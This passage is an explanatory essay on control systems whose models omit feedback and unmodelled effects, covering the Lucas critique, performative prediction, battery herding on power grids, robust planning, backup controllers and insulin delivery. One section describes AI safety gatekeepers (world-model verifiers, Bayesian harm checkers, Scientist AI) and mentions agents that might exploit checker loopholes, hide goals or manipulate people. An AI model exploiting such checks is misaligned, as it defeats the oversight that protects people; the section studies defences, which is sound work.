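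Retraining on the planner's own plans also needs a simulator or real trials, and real trials that fail can be expensive or dangerous. Adversarial training needs only recorded data, but it roughly doubles the computation for each training step. Its changes to the recorded states also have to be small, because a large change can make the recorded outcome wrong for the new state.

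## What happens when the decisions change the behaviour that was modelled?

Retraining corrects a model only if what it describes stays the same afterwards. The number of people who build houses in a valley, unlike the rain that falls there, depends on the government's flood policy. More people will build there if they expect the government to build a dam.

In any dynamic model, a decision can change the next state. People and rival systems can also respond to the decision *rule*, including by acting on decisions they only expect. The probabilities of the disturbances w then depend on the rule π and are written P(w | π) instead of P(w), so data collected under an old rule may be a poor guide to behaviour under a new one.

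### Many batteries with the same program

The battery controller treats prices as a disturbance because one battery is too small to change them. Suppose a thousand owners install the same program. All the batteries buy in hours 1 and 2, which raises both prices by 15 euros, and sell in hours 3 and 4, which lowers both by 15. Each battery earns −45 − 35 + 35 + 65 = 20 euros instead of 80, although the model was correct for a single battery.

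Now suppose that every controller uses yesterday's prices as its forecast, and that the price in each hour shifts in proportion to the number of batteries trading:

| Day | Forecast prices | Plan | Expected earnings | Actual prices | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 20, 50, 80 | Two-cycle | 80 | 45, 35, 35, 65 | 20 |
| 2 | 45, 35, 35, 65 | One-cycle | 30 | 30, 35, 50, 65 | 30 |
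| 3 | 30, 35, 50, 65 | Two-cycle | 50 | 45, 35, 35, 65 | 20 |

On day 2, buying in hour 1 and selling in hour 3 looks like a loss, so all the controllers drop that cycle. Hours 2 and 3 look equally cheap for the remaining purchase; suppose they all choose hour 2. Prices in hours 1 and 3 then return to normal, and the dropped cycle looks profitable again on day 3. The fleet switches back and forth indefinitely, and fresh data doesn't stop this.

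A mix of the two plans could last. If two-thirds of the batteries make two cycles and the rest make one, prices are 40, 35, 40 and 65. Both plans then earn 30 euros, so no owner gains by switching. If a randomly chosen tenth of the controllers updated their plans each day, the share making two cycles would settle between about 60% and 70%.

A company that owned the whole fleet could raise the average further, to 33 euros, by having only a third of the batteries make two cycles. Less trading leaves a wider gap between the prices in hours 1 and 3.

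### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem when they used models of the whole economy to compare government policies. They estimated the models from past data, simulated each policy and recommended the one with the best result. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such simulations could give no useful information about what the policies would do.

In the notation used for the battery, the standard model was

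x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t), θ, w(t))

where θ is a list of numbers estimated from the data, such as how strongly companies' investment responds to a tax cut. These numbers summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. If λ describes the government's rule, θ should therefore be θ(λ), and a new rule brings new values of θ.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy machinery. Earlier estimates had assumed that companies would expect any credit to be permanent. But a permanent credit also lowers the resale value of a machine, because new machines will still be cheap next year. If a company expects the credit to end, it can buy at a discount now and own a machine that is worth the full price later. In Lucas's model, the introduction of a credit raises the amount of machinery companies want in proportion to

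1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

Here r is the cost of capital and δ is the share of a machine's value lost to wear each year. The chance of a credit next year is p if there is one now and q if there is none.

With r at 14% and δ at 15%, a permanent credit (p = 1, q = 0) gives 0.29. A credit that usually stays off for five years and then lasts one year (p = 0, q = 0.2) gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas expected the true ratio to be somewhat smaller, because the calculation assumes that companies adjust fully within a year.

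A model whose parameters θ are wrong for a new policy may still forecast well under the old one. Lucas noted that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting for recent errors, which let them follow gradual changes in behaviour. Their success at forecasting a few months ahead was therefore no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

### Kydland and Prescott's two periods

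Kydland and Prescott (1977) went further in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, arguing that optimal control is the wrong tool for economic policy even if everyone agrees on the objective and the government knows exactly what effects its actions will have.

Their argument needs only two periods. Let u₁ and u₂ be the government's decisions, b₁ and b₂ the public's, and J the score for society. People choose b₁ partly by anticipating u₂. A government that plans everything in advance should choose u₂ so that

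∂J/∂u₂ + ∂J/∂b₂ × ∂b₂/∂u₂ + (∂J/∂b₁ + ∂J/∂b₂ × ∂b₂/∂b₁) × ∂b₁/∂u₂ = 0

The last product is the effect of u₂ on what people did earlier in anticipation of it. A government that waits until the second period to optimise leaves this product out, because b₁ has already happened. The two methods give the same result only if the product is zero.

Kydland and Prescott's example is a flood plain. Suppose houses there are worth 10 million euros to their owners, a dam costs taxpayers 15 million, and a flood without a dam would do 30 million of damage:

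| Outcome | Result for society (million euros) |
|---|---|
| No houses | 0 |
| Houses and a dam | −5 |
| Houses without a dam | −20 |

The government's best plan is to refuse to build a dam. Anyone who believes it will refuse won't build a house there, because the house would cost its owner more than it is worth. But once houses exist, building the dam is better than letting them flood. Buyers who foresee this build the houses, the government builds the dam, and society loses 5 million.

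This breaks the principle of optimality, under which the remaining steps of an optimal plan are still optimal when the time comes to take them. The best plan includes refusing to build the dam, but once there are houses to protect, refusing is no longer the best decision. Model predictive control replans at every step, so it would build the dam too.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that estimates how companies respond to an investment tax credit, optimises its policy, and repeats both steps after the companies have adapted. The process usually settled on one policy, but that policy was always worse than some simple rule, typically by a substantial amount. In one case the economy improved for two rounds, then deteriorated after the third and ended up worse than if the government had never varied the credit. In another, the fluctuations grew with every round.

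### Rules and models of expectations

Kydland and Prescott recommended using economic theory to compare rules, then choosing one that works well and making it hard to change. For example, a legislature could delay every change to the rule by two years, except in emergencies. They preferred simple rules because the public can easily see when a government breaks one. In the flood plain example, a law against building there would be enough.

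A fixed rule may work badly when something unforeseen happens. Lucas accepted that officials free to use their own judgement might outperform every rule. But he argued that nobody could establish this beforehand, because economists can only predict how people will respond to a policy they understand.

Economists also began to model people's expectations explicitly. For each proposed rule, such a model calculates what people would do if they anticipated the rule's effects correctly on average, and the economist compares the results. In *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, Taylor (2013) recalls that the critique left an impression of a "mission impossible" and drew researchers away from monetary policy. But he considers it constructive, because Lucas's examples suggested how to build the new models. Herschel Grossman proposed modelling the policymakers' choices as well.

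These models depend on how well people actually anticipate policy. Estrella and Fuhrer describe the critique as applying to people who look ahead and can observe that the policy has changed. Keynesian economists doubted that the critique explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s.

Kydland and Prescott claim that control theory can't be made to work for economic planning. This is convincing for a government that optimises afresh each year, but less so for one that can commit itself to a rule. A program could still search for the best rule if it had a good model of how people would respond to each one, and if people trusted the government to keep to the chosen rule.

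### Performative prediction

A model can change behaviour even if nobody looks ahead. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the settings of the model, D(θ) for the data that result from using it, and ℓ for its error on one case. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data it brings about:

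PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest such risk. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would not change it.

The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. Their numbers also work as a story about loans. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank's predictions had no influence, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the default rate:

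| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the bank used predictions | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the prediction from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and towards 75%. The optimal model exaggerates the risk, but its average error is smaller because it pushes more borrowers into default, which makes outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the model minimises prediction error. Both the bank and its borrowers might prefer fewer defaults.

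Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model. The other two numbers describe the error formula: γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

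If any one of these conditions is not met, retraining can fail to converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts ½ or more and 1 if it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. The battery fleet behaves the same way, because a small change in the forecast can switch every battery to another plan.

When the data respond only weakly to the model, the stable and optimal models are close together, at most 2εL/γ apart, where L is the most the error can change per unit change in the data. When the data respond more strongly, the stable model can perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a case where the usual methods converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

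More recent work extends the theory to other ways of learning. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any program that learns step by step converges to stability if its average disadvantage against the best fixed model in hindsight shrinks to zero. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes another variant of retraining, which adds a penalty that prevents large jumps between rounds. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the same quantity determines whether retraining converges and whether a model can give reliable margins of error once it has settled.

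In the original theory, a model produces the same data whenever someone uses it. This poorly describes borrowers who learn from experience or house buyers who anticipate a future dam.

### Replaying past demand

Ignoring such feedback is sometimes reasonable. When a shop orders more toothpaste from its supplier, its customers don't see the order and have no reason to want more toothpaste. Madeka and colleagues relied on this at Amazon in *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), which treats stock control as a "largely exogenous" problem, meaning that most of what the system has to predict does not depend on its own orders.

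A program can then replay past demand with different orders. Suppose the records show demand for 4, 6 and 5 items on three days. If the shop had received 4 items each morning, it would have missed two sales on the second day and one on the third. The program can work this out even if the shop never ordered that way, because only the stock changes, and simple arithmetic gives the new stock levels. The shop therefore doesn't need random experiments like the ones Google needed on its server floor.

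Madeka and colleagues trained a neural network on modified historical data of this kind. Their simulator was smooth enough for gradient methods, and it included random delivery times, sales lost when stock ran out, and prices that Amazon changed to match competitors. They reported results from a large-scale deployment.

Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues later applied a similar method to perishable goods and to products with two suppliers, using only information a company would have had at the time (*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, 2025). According to *DeepStock* (2026), a learned system has managed replenishment for every product on Alibaba's own retail platform since at least October 2025. Its developers built in the traditional idea of a "base stock", a target level that each order tops the stock up to, partly because standard learning methods had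 given mixed results and orders that were hard to interpret.

The assumption is weakest when the shelf is empty. Sales records then omit what customers would have bought, so someone has to estimate it. Customers may also buy another brand or stop coming, in which case today's order does affect tomorrow's demand. If one program orders for a very large retailer, a big order may use up a supplier's capacity and make delivery times longer than any in the records. A retailer can check for some of these effects by randomly varying its stock of a few products.

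### Batteries on the Belgian and Dutch grids

The assumption is much harder to defend for batteries that react to the same electricity price. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand equal from moment to moment. Companies that deviate from their schedules pay or receive an *imbalance price*, which is high when the grid is short of electricity. According to TenneT's *Balancing markets*, the Dutch operator publishes this price in real time so that companies can deviate on purpose when that helps the grid, which is called *passive balancing*.

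Passive balancing has worked well in Belgium. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) describes how small power plants, many of them in greenhouses, began following the price after a reform in 2012 and provided up to 200 MW of support. By 2024 Belgium had 4.5 times as much wind and solar capacity as in 2012, but the operator's contracted reserves had stayed about the same. The study attributes the steady reserves partly to passive balancing.

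When too many batteries respond to an imbalance on the grid, they cause a new one. If the grid is 100 MW short and 300 MW of batteries discharge at once, the shortage becomes a surplus of 200 MW. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with Belgian market data from 2023. The simulated batteries discharge at full power when the latest published price is above one threshold and charge at full power when it is below another. They receive the price about two minutes late, and their control rule doesn't account for their own effect on it.

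With 200 MW of these batteries, the operator's balancing costs fell by about 12.5%. With more, the savings shrank, and at 450 MW and above the costs were higher than with no extra batteries. By then, the operator was paying power plants to correct the batteries' overreactions.

Profit per megawatt fell as the fleet grew, but reacting to the price was still profitable at 450 MW, so no owner had a financial reason to stop. The price signal also did not fully reflect the problem, because companies settle their imbalances over 15 minutes and minute-to-minute swings largely cancelled out over that period.

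The simulation leaves out electricity reserves shared with neighbouring countries, and smarter controllers might do less harm. However, *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (2025) finds that overreaction is common even in an idealised model with only two companies that learn from experience.

Automated decisions have already changed how the Dutch power grid behaves. According to ACM's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a proposal to change the Dutch grid rules, TenneT is seeing large swings between surplus and shortage more and more often as fast equipment reacts to the published price. These swings are faster than TenneT's own reserves can follow. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators* attributes such swings to the sudden, simultaneous use of passive balancing.

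When the grid swings between shortage and surplus within a quarter of an hour, Dutch rules can set a separate price for each, which makes passive balancing less profitable. RVO (2025), a Dutch government agency, found that home batteries paid for themselves only through passive balancing, and only at current prices. It warned that even this return was in doubt because periods with such swings were becoming more frequent. The proposed rule change would limit how fast equipment may respond, and Elia, the Belgian grid operator, is considering a similar limit for batteries.

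## How can a system allow for what its model leaves out?

The simplest protection against an incomplete model is to keep measuring. In the earlier example of a model that underestimates growth, the prediction was 31% too low after twenty steps. A system that measures the quantity after every step starts each prediction from the true value, so each prediction is only 1.8% too low, even though the model's growth rate is still wrong.

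Engineers call this use of measurements *feedback*. Suppose a server room is at its target of 25°C, and some equipment that the model omits warms it by half a degree per step. With a fixed plan, the room would reach 35°C after twenty steps. If the program replans at every step, it measures 25.5°C and cools the room by half a degree, but the equipment adds half a degree back, so the room stays at 25.5°C. To remove the remaining gap, the program can add its latest prediction error to its next prediction. It then cools the room by a full degree, and the room returns to 25°C even though the model still omits the equipment.

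### What feedback can't correct

Some decisions are irreversible. A drone that hits a wire missing from its map detects the wire too late. If the battery's owner sells the emergency reserve an hour before a power cut, replanning can't restore the reserve.

Feedback also can't correct an effect that no sensor measures, such as battery wear. If a server room's only thermometer sits next to a cold-air vent, feedback will keep the air there at the right temperature and let the servers overheat.

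Delays can turn a correction into a new disturbance. Suppose a room has been 1 degree too warm for some time, and a controller starts to correct the whole measured deviation at every step, without allowing for the age of its measurements:

| Age of the measurement | Deviation from the target at each step (°C) |
|---|---|
| Current | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One step old | 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1 |
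| Two steps old | 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4 |

If the measurements are one step old, the temperature swings forever, and if they are two steps old, the swings grow. A planner can avoid this by including the delay in its model, but it still can't respond to an unexpected change before the measurement arrives. Gammelli and colleagues describe a quadrotor drone that might update its flight controls 200 times a second and its plan ten times a second, but its three-dimensional map only twice a second. At 10 metres per second, the drone flies 5 metres between map updates.

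### Doyle's counterexample

A controller that works from an estimated state can be far less tolerant of model error than one that observes the state exactly. By the 1970s, engineers knew that the optimal controller has a guaranteed safety margin when the model is linear, the cost is quadratic and the state is observed exactly. Such a controller keeps the system stable even if the actuator (the motor or valve that carries out decisions) is only a little over half as strong as the model assumes, or many times stronger.

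In 1978, the control theorist John Doyle showed that no such guarantee exists when a Kalman filter estimates the state. His counterexample has two state variables, one decision u and one sensor y:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and σ is the intensity of the disturbance w. If the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, the system can be stable only if

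m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

With q and σ both equal to 1, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is 6% stronger or 8% weaker than expected. With both equal to 1,000, it becomes unstable if the actuator is only 0.09% stronger. Doyle could make the tolerance as small as he liked by choosing larger values, although both the filter and the controller were optimal for the model.

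This system is unstable without control, but Doyle noted that stable systems can have the same problem. He concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design. They can often recover some tolerance by designing the filter as if extra noise entered through the actuator. In Doyle's system, with q equal to 1 and this imaginary noise very strong, the actuator can be from about half to six times its modelled strength. This method makes the filter give more weight to sensor readings, so real sensor noise affects the controls more.

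### Planning with several models

The rules for scoring plans when prices are uncertain also work when the right model is uncertain. For a set M of possible models, let J(u, m) be the score of plan u under model m. *Robust planning* maximises the worst-case score, the minimum of J(u, m) over all m in M. *Stochastic planning* gives each model a probability pₘ and maximises the expected score, Σ pₘ J(u, m). *Distributionally robust planning* maximises the lowest expected score over a set of possible probability distributions on M.

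Suppose the battery may have a fault that shows only when it discharges. A healthy battery delivers 0.9 MWh for each megawatt-hour bought, and a faulty one delivers 0.5. At the original prices of 30, 20, 50 and 80 euros, the two best plans earn:

| Plan | Healthy | Faulty | Average if the chance of a fault is 10% | Lowest average if that chance is 5–40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-cycle: buy at 30 and 20, sell at 50 and 80 | **67** | 15 | **61.8** | **46.2** |
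| One-cycle: buy at 20, sell at 80 | 52 | **20** | 48.8 | 39.2 |

The robust planner chooses the one-cycle plan, while the other two methods choose the two-cycle plan. The one-cycle plan earns 5 euros more if the battery is faulty, but at a 10% chance of a fault it earns 13 euros a day less on average. A distributionally robust planner would switch to the one-cycle plan only if it had to allow for a chance of a fault above 75%.

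A planner can allow for prediction error by leaving a margin between its plan and any limit it must respect. Suppose a server room must stay below 27°C, and each step can add as much as 0.3 degrees of error, which carries over to later steps. A robust plan needs a margin of 1.5 degrees after five steps, so it must aim for 25.5°C or less and use more electricity. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 degrees, a margin of 0.55 degrees keeps the chance of exceeding the limit at the fifth step to 5%. But this smaller margin may not be enough if the errors all go in the same direction.

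A robust planner can reduce its margin by accounting for its own later corrections. If feedback halves the existing error at each step, the total error never exceeds 0.6 degrees, however long the plan is. Engineers call this *tube-based* control because the true state stays within a tube around the planned path.

None of these methods allows for a failure that nobody included in the set of possibilities. Adding possibilities gives broader protection, but if a planner allows for every conceivable failure, its safest plan may be never to trade.

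### Updating the model during use

A controller can also correct its model as it goes. For the battery's efficiency η, the standard method is a running version of least squares. After buying u and seeing the charge rise by y, the program calculates

S ← λS + u²

η ← η + (u/S)(y − ηu)

S measures how much information the program has collected. The *forgetting factor* λ, slightly below 1, gives older data less weight, so the estimate can track the battery as it ages.

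This works badly if the data stop varying. The three purchases in the earlier example gave an S of 2.25. With a λ of 0.95, another purchase of 1 MWh would get 32% of the weight in the new estimate. If the battery first stood idle for 60 hours, S would fall to 0.10 and the same purchase would get 91% of the weight, so one bad meter reading could ruin the estimate.

Good control makes this more likely, because it keeps conditions steady. Engineers can stop the program from forgetting during quiet periods, limit how far the estimate may move, or add small deliberate variations to the decisions. These variations make each day's decisions slightly worse but improve the model later. An adaptive controller can also react to changes it caused, as the fleet of batteries did when every controller copied yesterday's prices.

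### Limits and backup controllers

The simplest protection outside the planner is to restrict what the system can do, as Google did with its cooling settings and Waymo did by keeping cars away from roads likely to flood. This doesn't require a better model, but it gives up any gains available outside those limits.

A second controller can take over when the planner gets into trouble. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to critics of a proposal described below, gives the example of the *black-box simplex* architecture. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. Before each step, the program only has to check that the simple controller could still recover afterwards, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is always safe.

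For example, suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the program checks for obstacles every half second. Braking takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, and the car covers 10 metres between checks. The backup must therefore take over once an obstacle is within 50 metres. This calculation doesn't depend on the planner, so the planner can be as complicated as its designers like.

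A backup controller still depends on the brakes and the road. On ice, the brakes might slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared, and it would need 100 metres to stop. The backup controller has a model too, but a much smaller one that engineers can test more thoroughly.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

The system needs some way to notice that its model no longer applies. One method compares each measurement y with the prediction ŷ and raises an alarm if

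|y − ŷ| > kσ

where σ is the usual size of the error and k sets the sensitivity. With errors that follow a bell curve, a k of 3 gives a false alarm in 0.27% of readings. At ten readings a second, that is 97 false alarms an hour. A k of 5 reduces this to about one every two days, but a real fault then has to be larger before the system notices it. Real errors also tend to include more extreme values than a bell curve does, which makes false alarms more common.

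Another method is to check for inputs unlike the training data. Recent experiments suggest that this works for some kinds of unfamiliarity and not others. A simple alarm based on distance from the training data would have flagged the low-resolution images that caused errors in Singh's world model. But the familiarity tests that Tian and colleagues tried identified failing plans little or no better than guessing would, because the planner had already selected plans whose predicted futures looked normal.

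Comparing predictions with measurements would be harder to fool in this way, but it reveals an error only after the system has acted. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulator used three extra springs to represent the bat's soft rubber. This approximation has no proven error limit, but a monitor could compare its predictions with real shots and switch to a backup if they differed too much.

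Detection helps only if the system also has a safe response. Waymo's car detected the flood water but kept going. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger, and a hospital ventilator can't simply switch itself off.

### A separate world model as a safety check

Some researchers want to extend such protections to AI agents that act across many parts of life. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose letting an AI act only after a separate program has checked what it wants to do. This requires three parts:

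- a world model, which predicts the effects of the AI's outputs
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the outputs meet the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that they don't

The AI itself can remain a black box. Unlike an ordinary objective, the specification can be satisfied completely. Once a plan passes, the AI gains nothing by searching for one that scores better on safety, which removes some of the pressure to exploit mistakes in the specification.

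The proof is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how this weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Google's server-floor controller takes 2,880 steps a day. If ε were one in a thousand, the formula would guarantee only a 6% chance of a safe day. To guarantee a 99% chance, ε would have to be about one in 290,000. Many model errors do no harm, so the real risk could be much lower than the proof guarantees.

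A checker may also be unsure which world model is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' estimates could outvote that person. Instead, the checker uses the theory τ that maximises

P(τ | data) × P(harm | action, τ)

Suppose there are three theories:

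| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 30% | **0.027** |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The average chance of harm is 3.7%, so a checker with a 5% limit would allow the action. The cautious rule selects theory B, which gives a 30% chance of harm, so the action would be blocked.

The paper includes a proof that, with enough independent data, the true chance of harm is no higher than the chance under the selected theory. If theory C is true in this example, the program doesn't yet have enough data, because the real chance is 90%. The proof also requires the true theory to be one of the candidates and to start with a probability above zero. If the true theory is missing, more data will favour the candidates that best match the observations, and these may all leave out the same danger.

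*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker of this kind called Scientist AI. It would consider different reasonable interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the chance that an action breaks the rule under at least one of them, and block the action if the chance is too high. A simpler AI with narrower powers could then take over. The checker would also reject questions that assume something almost impossible, because a conditional probability, P(A and B)/P(B), is undefined when P(B) is zero, and an agent might exploit that.

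The checker should have no goals, because otherwise it might approve harmful actions that served them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a predictor can be trained to have none. It would learn "someone claimed X" separately from "X is true", and training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. To cause serious harm, it would then have to make many coordinated errors that nothing in training encourages. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that makes such errors.

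This result concerns hidden goals and doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It measures safety against the best conclusions that can be drawn from the available data and the predictor's starting assumptions, which may be wrong about the world.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in its software would not make it fail, but they did not prove that it would land safely. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, about 80% of the risk of failure in Mars missions comes from causes other than software.

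Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are much harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, whereas predicting the effects of a new virus could require simulating a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of the starting state of what it simulates.

A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed narrower checks, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens. Such a proof is more realistic than predicting the effects of every possible sequence, but it gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list of pathogens.

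Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replies that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can give 50°C as a temperature's upper limit without predicting the value. A proof based on such a *sound overapproximation* holds as long as the real behaviour is among the possibilities the model allows. This works well where engineers know limits that are both reliable and tight enough. If servers must stay below 27°C, a model with a limit of 50°C can't show that any plan is safe, so the checker would have to block them all. One sceptic asks in the comments how anyone would construct an overapproximation of human psychology, which a checker would need to prevent an AI from manipulating people.

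Ammann also recommends a runtime monitor and a backup controller in case the model is wrong. Another commenter, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal, likes the monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but the monitor still makes sense if the proof depends on assumptions that someone can check during operation.

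Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that their approach makes those assumptions explicit. They add that if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because an AI might need to understand only one way of causing harm, while a checker has to cover them all. People may also be unable to inspect what the AI knows.

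### Progress by 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and says they are still hard to build. Scientist AI is also at an early stage. The 2026 paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero, the non-profit behind the work, describes the result in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the researchers have proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

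Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the most direct attempt to build the tools for such checks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million. In 2024, the programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

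ARIA has since changed the plan. It cancelled a phase that would have trained specialised AI to use the tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected many of them to gain the necessary skills anyway. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that ARIA moved the £18 million for that phase into the tools themselves. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

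The first applications of ARIA's programme are in cybersecurity. Software is easier to verify than a hospital or an economy because its rules are already written down, although a proof about a program still assumes that the hardware works. An earlier US military programme used verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by testers. ARIA hopes to move on to physical systems such as energy and transport, where engineers would certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. Its programme ends in late 2027.

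## How well do these systems perform without people, and what do people add?

A person who can step in is another protection against an incomplete model. Whether this improves the results depends on how well the system works alone and on what the person knows that the model leaves out. Evidence on both is limited because companies rarely run the same system with and without people under similar conditions. Many researchers don't test their controllers on real equipment. Of 28 studies of data-centre control in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, 18 used only simulation and five used physical hardware or a working facility.

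### Process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have the longest record of using these systems. In a survey published in 2003, Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell counted more than 4,500 installations of model predictive control, most of them in refining and petrochemicals. In a survey that the International Federation of Automatic Control published in 2017, 78% of its industry committee's members said the method had a high impact. Only the simple feedback controllers found in almost every factory scored higher.

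Much of the profit comes from running closer to a limit. Suppose a product may contain at most 5% impurity, and the impurity varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. To stay within the limit 95% of the time, the plant has to aim for about 4.0%. If a better controller halves the variation, the plant can aim for 4.5% and spend less energy on purification.

The share of the improvement that comes from automation is harder to measure, because plants usually compare the months before and after installation, and raw materials and equipment may also have changed in between. The number of installations suggests that companies find the method worthwhile, but it doesn't show how the controller compares with a skilled operator.

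A controller may make adjustments every minute without anyone approving each one. Operators set the limits, watch the plant, and can switch the controller off if its model no longer matches the plant.

### Automated insulin delivery

The evidence for automated insulin delivery is much stronger because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and a program adjusts an insulin pump. The usual measure of success is *time in range*, the share of time that glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L.

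Most commercial systems are *hybrid*, meaning the user still announces each meal, usually with an estimate of its carbohydrates. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* combines 37 randomised trials. Average time in range was 70.8% in studies of adults and 64.1% in studies where the average age was under 18.

People who use an insulin pump can forecast their meals, but the program that controls the pump can't. Insulin from a pump acts slowly, so a program that waits for glucose to rise responds too late. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of programs that deal with unannounced meals. Many of the studies used simulated patients. The programs typically took 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal. The median program detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections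 were correct. At those rates, a program used by someone who eats three meals a day would miss a meal about every three days and detect one that didn't happen about every five days. A false detection can be dangerous if the program responds with insulin that the person doesn't need.

The CLOSE IT trial is the most direct test of what meal announcements add. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) gave adults with type 1 diabetes an open-source insulin delivery system and had them announce meals for 12 weeks. They then randomly assigned 36 people to stop announcing meals and 37 to continue, for another 12 weeks.

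| Group | Time in range before | Time in range after |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped announcing meals | 69% | 66% |
| Continued | 70% | 69% |

After adjustment for starting values, the group that stopped reporting meals to the program spent 2.2 percentage points less time in range, or about half an hour less a day. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.2 points (an hour and a half a day) to a gain of 1.7 points. On average, reporting every meal seems to have helped only a little.

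The result may not apply to everyone. In *Fully closed-loop systems*, Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) point out that the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. They also note that the software has more adjustable settings than any other system and few specialists know how to optimise them. The software forecasts glucose but calculates doses with fixed rules, so it isn't a full planner like the battery controller.

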